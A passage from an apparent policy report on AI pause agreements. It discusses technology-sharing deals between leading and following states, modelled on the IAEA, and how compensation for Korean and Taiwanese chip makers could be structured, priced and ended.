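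They suggest that leading countries could offer these benefits only to states that join safety agreements, but they warn of several problems. The benefits might spread through ordinary trade anyway, making the offer worth little. Leading countries might break their promises or refuse to share anything strategically important. Sharing could also help people misuse AI or bring more competitors into the race. And a powerful state could restrict trade, then offer to lift the restrictions in return for an agreement that mainly served its own interests. A treaty that denied chips to outsiders would be open to this last criticism.

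*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary GovAI draft, models a deal in which a leader shares technology with a follower in return for restraint. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower one of its older ones, so the gap between them stays the same. The follower does no research. If either side breaks the deal, the deal ends for good and the follower may start racing again. While the deal lasts, the follower still gets better technology, the leader is sure to reach the decisive breakthrough first, and both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is testing new technology.

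The size of the gap between leader and follower can decide whether the deal works. In one of their examples, a follower that is one discovery behind prefers to race, because it has a good chance of winning. A leader that is three or more discoveries ahead prefers to stop sharing, because the follower is no longer much of a threat. Only a gap of two makes both willing to cooperate. With other parameter values, a follower that is far enough behind gives up without a deal. If ordinary AI advances are valuable enough, no gap prevents a race.

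Cash compensation can fail where sharing technology works, because the leader moves further ahead while it pays. Suppose the leader would stop paying once it was ten discoveries ahead. A follower nine discoveries behind would expect the payments to end soon, so it would start racing while it still had a chance. The leader would foresee this and stop paying at nine, so the follower would race at eight, and so on back to the start. Neither would then agree to the deal. In the model, this happens when discoveries come quickly, though in other cases only cash works.

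The leader continues its research in this model, so the deal is not a pause. If the United States and China both stopped, the gap between them would not widen, and cash payments would be less likely to collapse for this reason. But the leader would run out of new discoveries to share, and giving China older ones would shrink the American lead.

Stafford and Trager compare their deal to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's offer of civilian nuclear technology. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most suppliers provided this technology only to countries that joined non-proliferation agreements. However, some of the studies they cite found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Shared AI research could have the same effect if a follower learned from it how to build frontier models.

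### How long to pay, and what should end it

Compensation should probably shrink each year, because memory prices might have fallen even without a pause and workers will have had time to find other jobs. If the payers covered the full $139 billion in the first year and cut the payment by a fifth of that amount each year after, five years would cost $417 billion instead of $695 billion.

The rules also need to discourage inflated claims. A country could exaggerate its loss fivefold by counting gross exports, share prices and announced data centres, as in the earlier invented example. Companies might also change their behaviour to get more compensation. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making a refrigerant. The credits were worth so much that some factories appear to have produced extra gas to destroy it.

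The Multilateral Fund deals with this partly through cut-off dates. It does not pay to convert factories built after July 1995 for older chemicals such as CFCs, or after September 2007 for HCFCs, which replaced many of them. Nobody can profit by building a factory after the cut-off and then seeking money to convert it. A fund for chip makers could exclude any plant begun after negotiations opened. It could then pay for a fixed number of chips, based on the difference between an agreed price and the market price. A company could not increase its payment by cutting output or claiming it would have sold more, but the fund would need buyers' records to check the market price.

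Aid could also preserve the capacity that a pause was meant to limit. If the agreement limits chip production, money that keeps idle AI chip lines ready to restart would undermine it. The Multilateral Fund requires companies to scrap the equipment it pays to replace, and a pause agreement could require the same for surplus AI packaging lines. The problem matters little under a cap on training runs, which does not restrict chip factories.

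Korea and Taiwan would have good reason not to scrap anything until they were paid. Their factories are their main source of bargaining power, and the payers might lose interest once the factories were gone. The payers could reduce this fear by putting two or three years of compensation in an account that neither side controlled, with money released as inspectors confirmed each step of the scrapping.

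The payments could end when the pause ended, when chip income recovered to the baseline, or when inspectors found that the recipient had broken the rules. If the payers stopped for any other reason, Korea and Taiwan should be free to sell to outsiders again. The threat of those sales would give the payers a reason to continue, but only while Korea and Taiwan still had the factories to make the chips.
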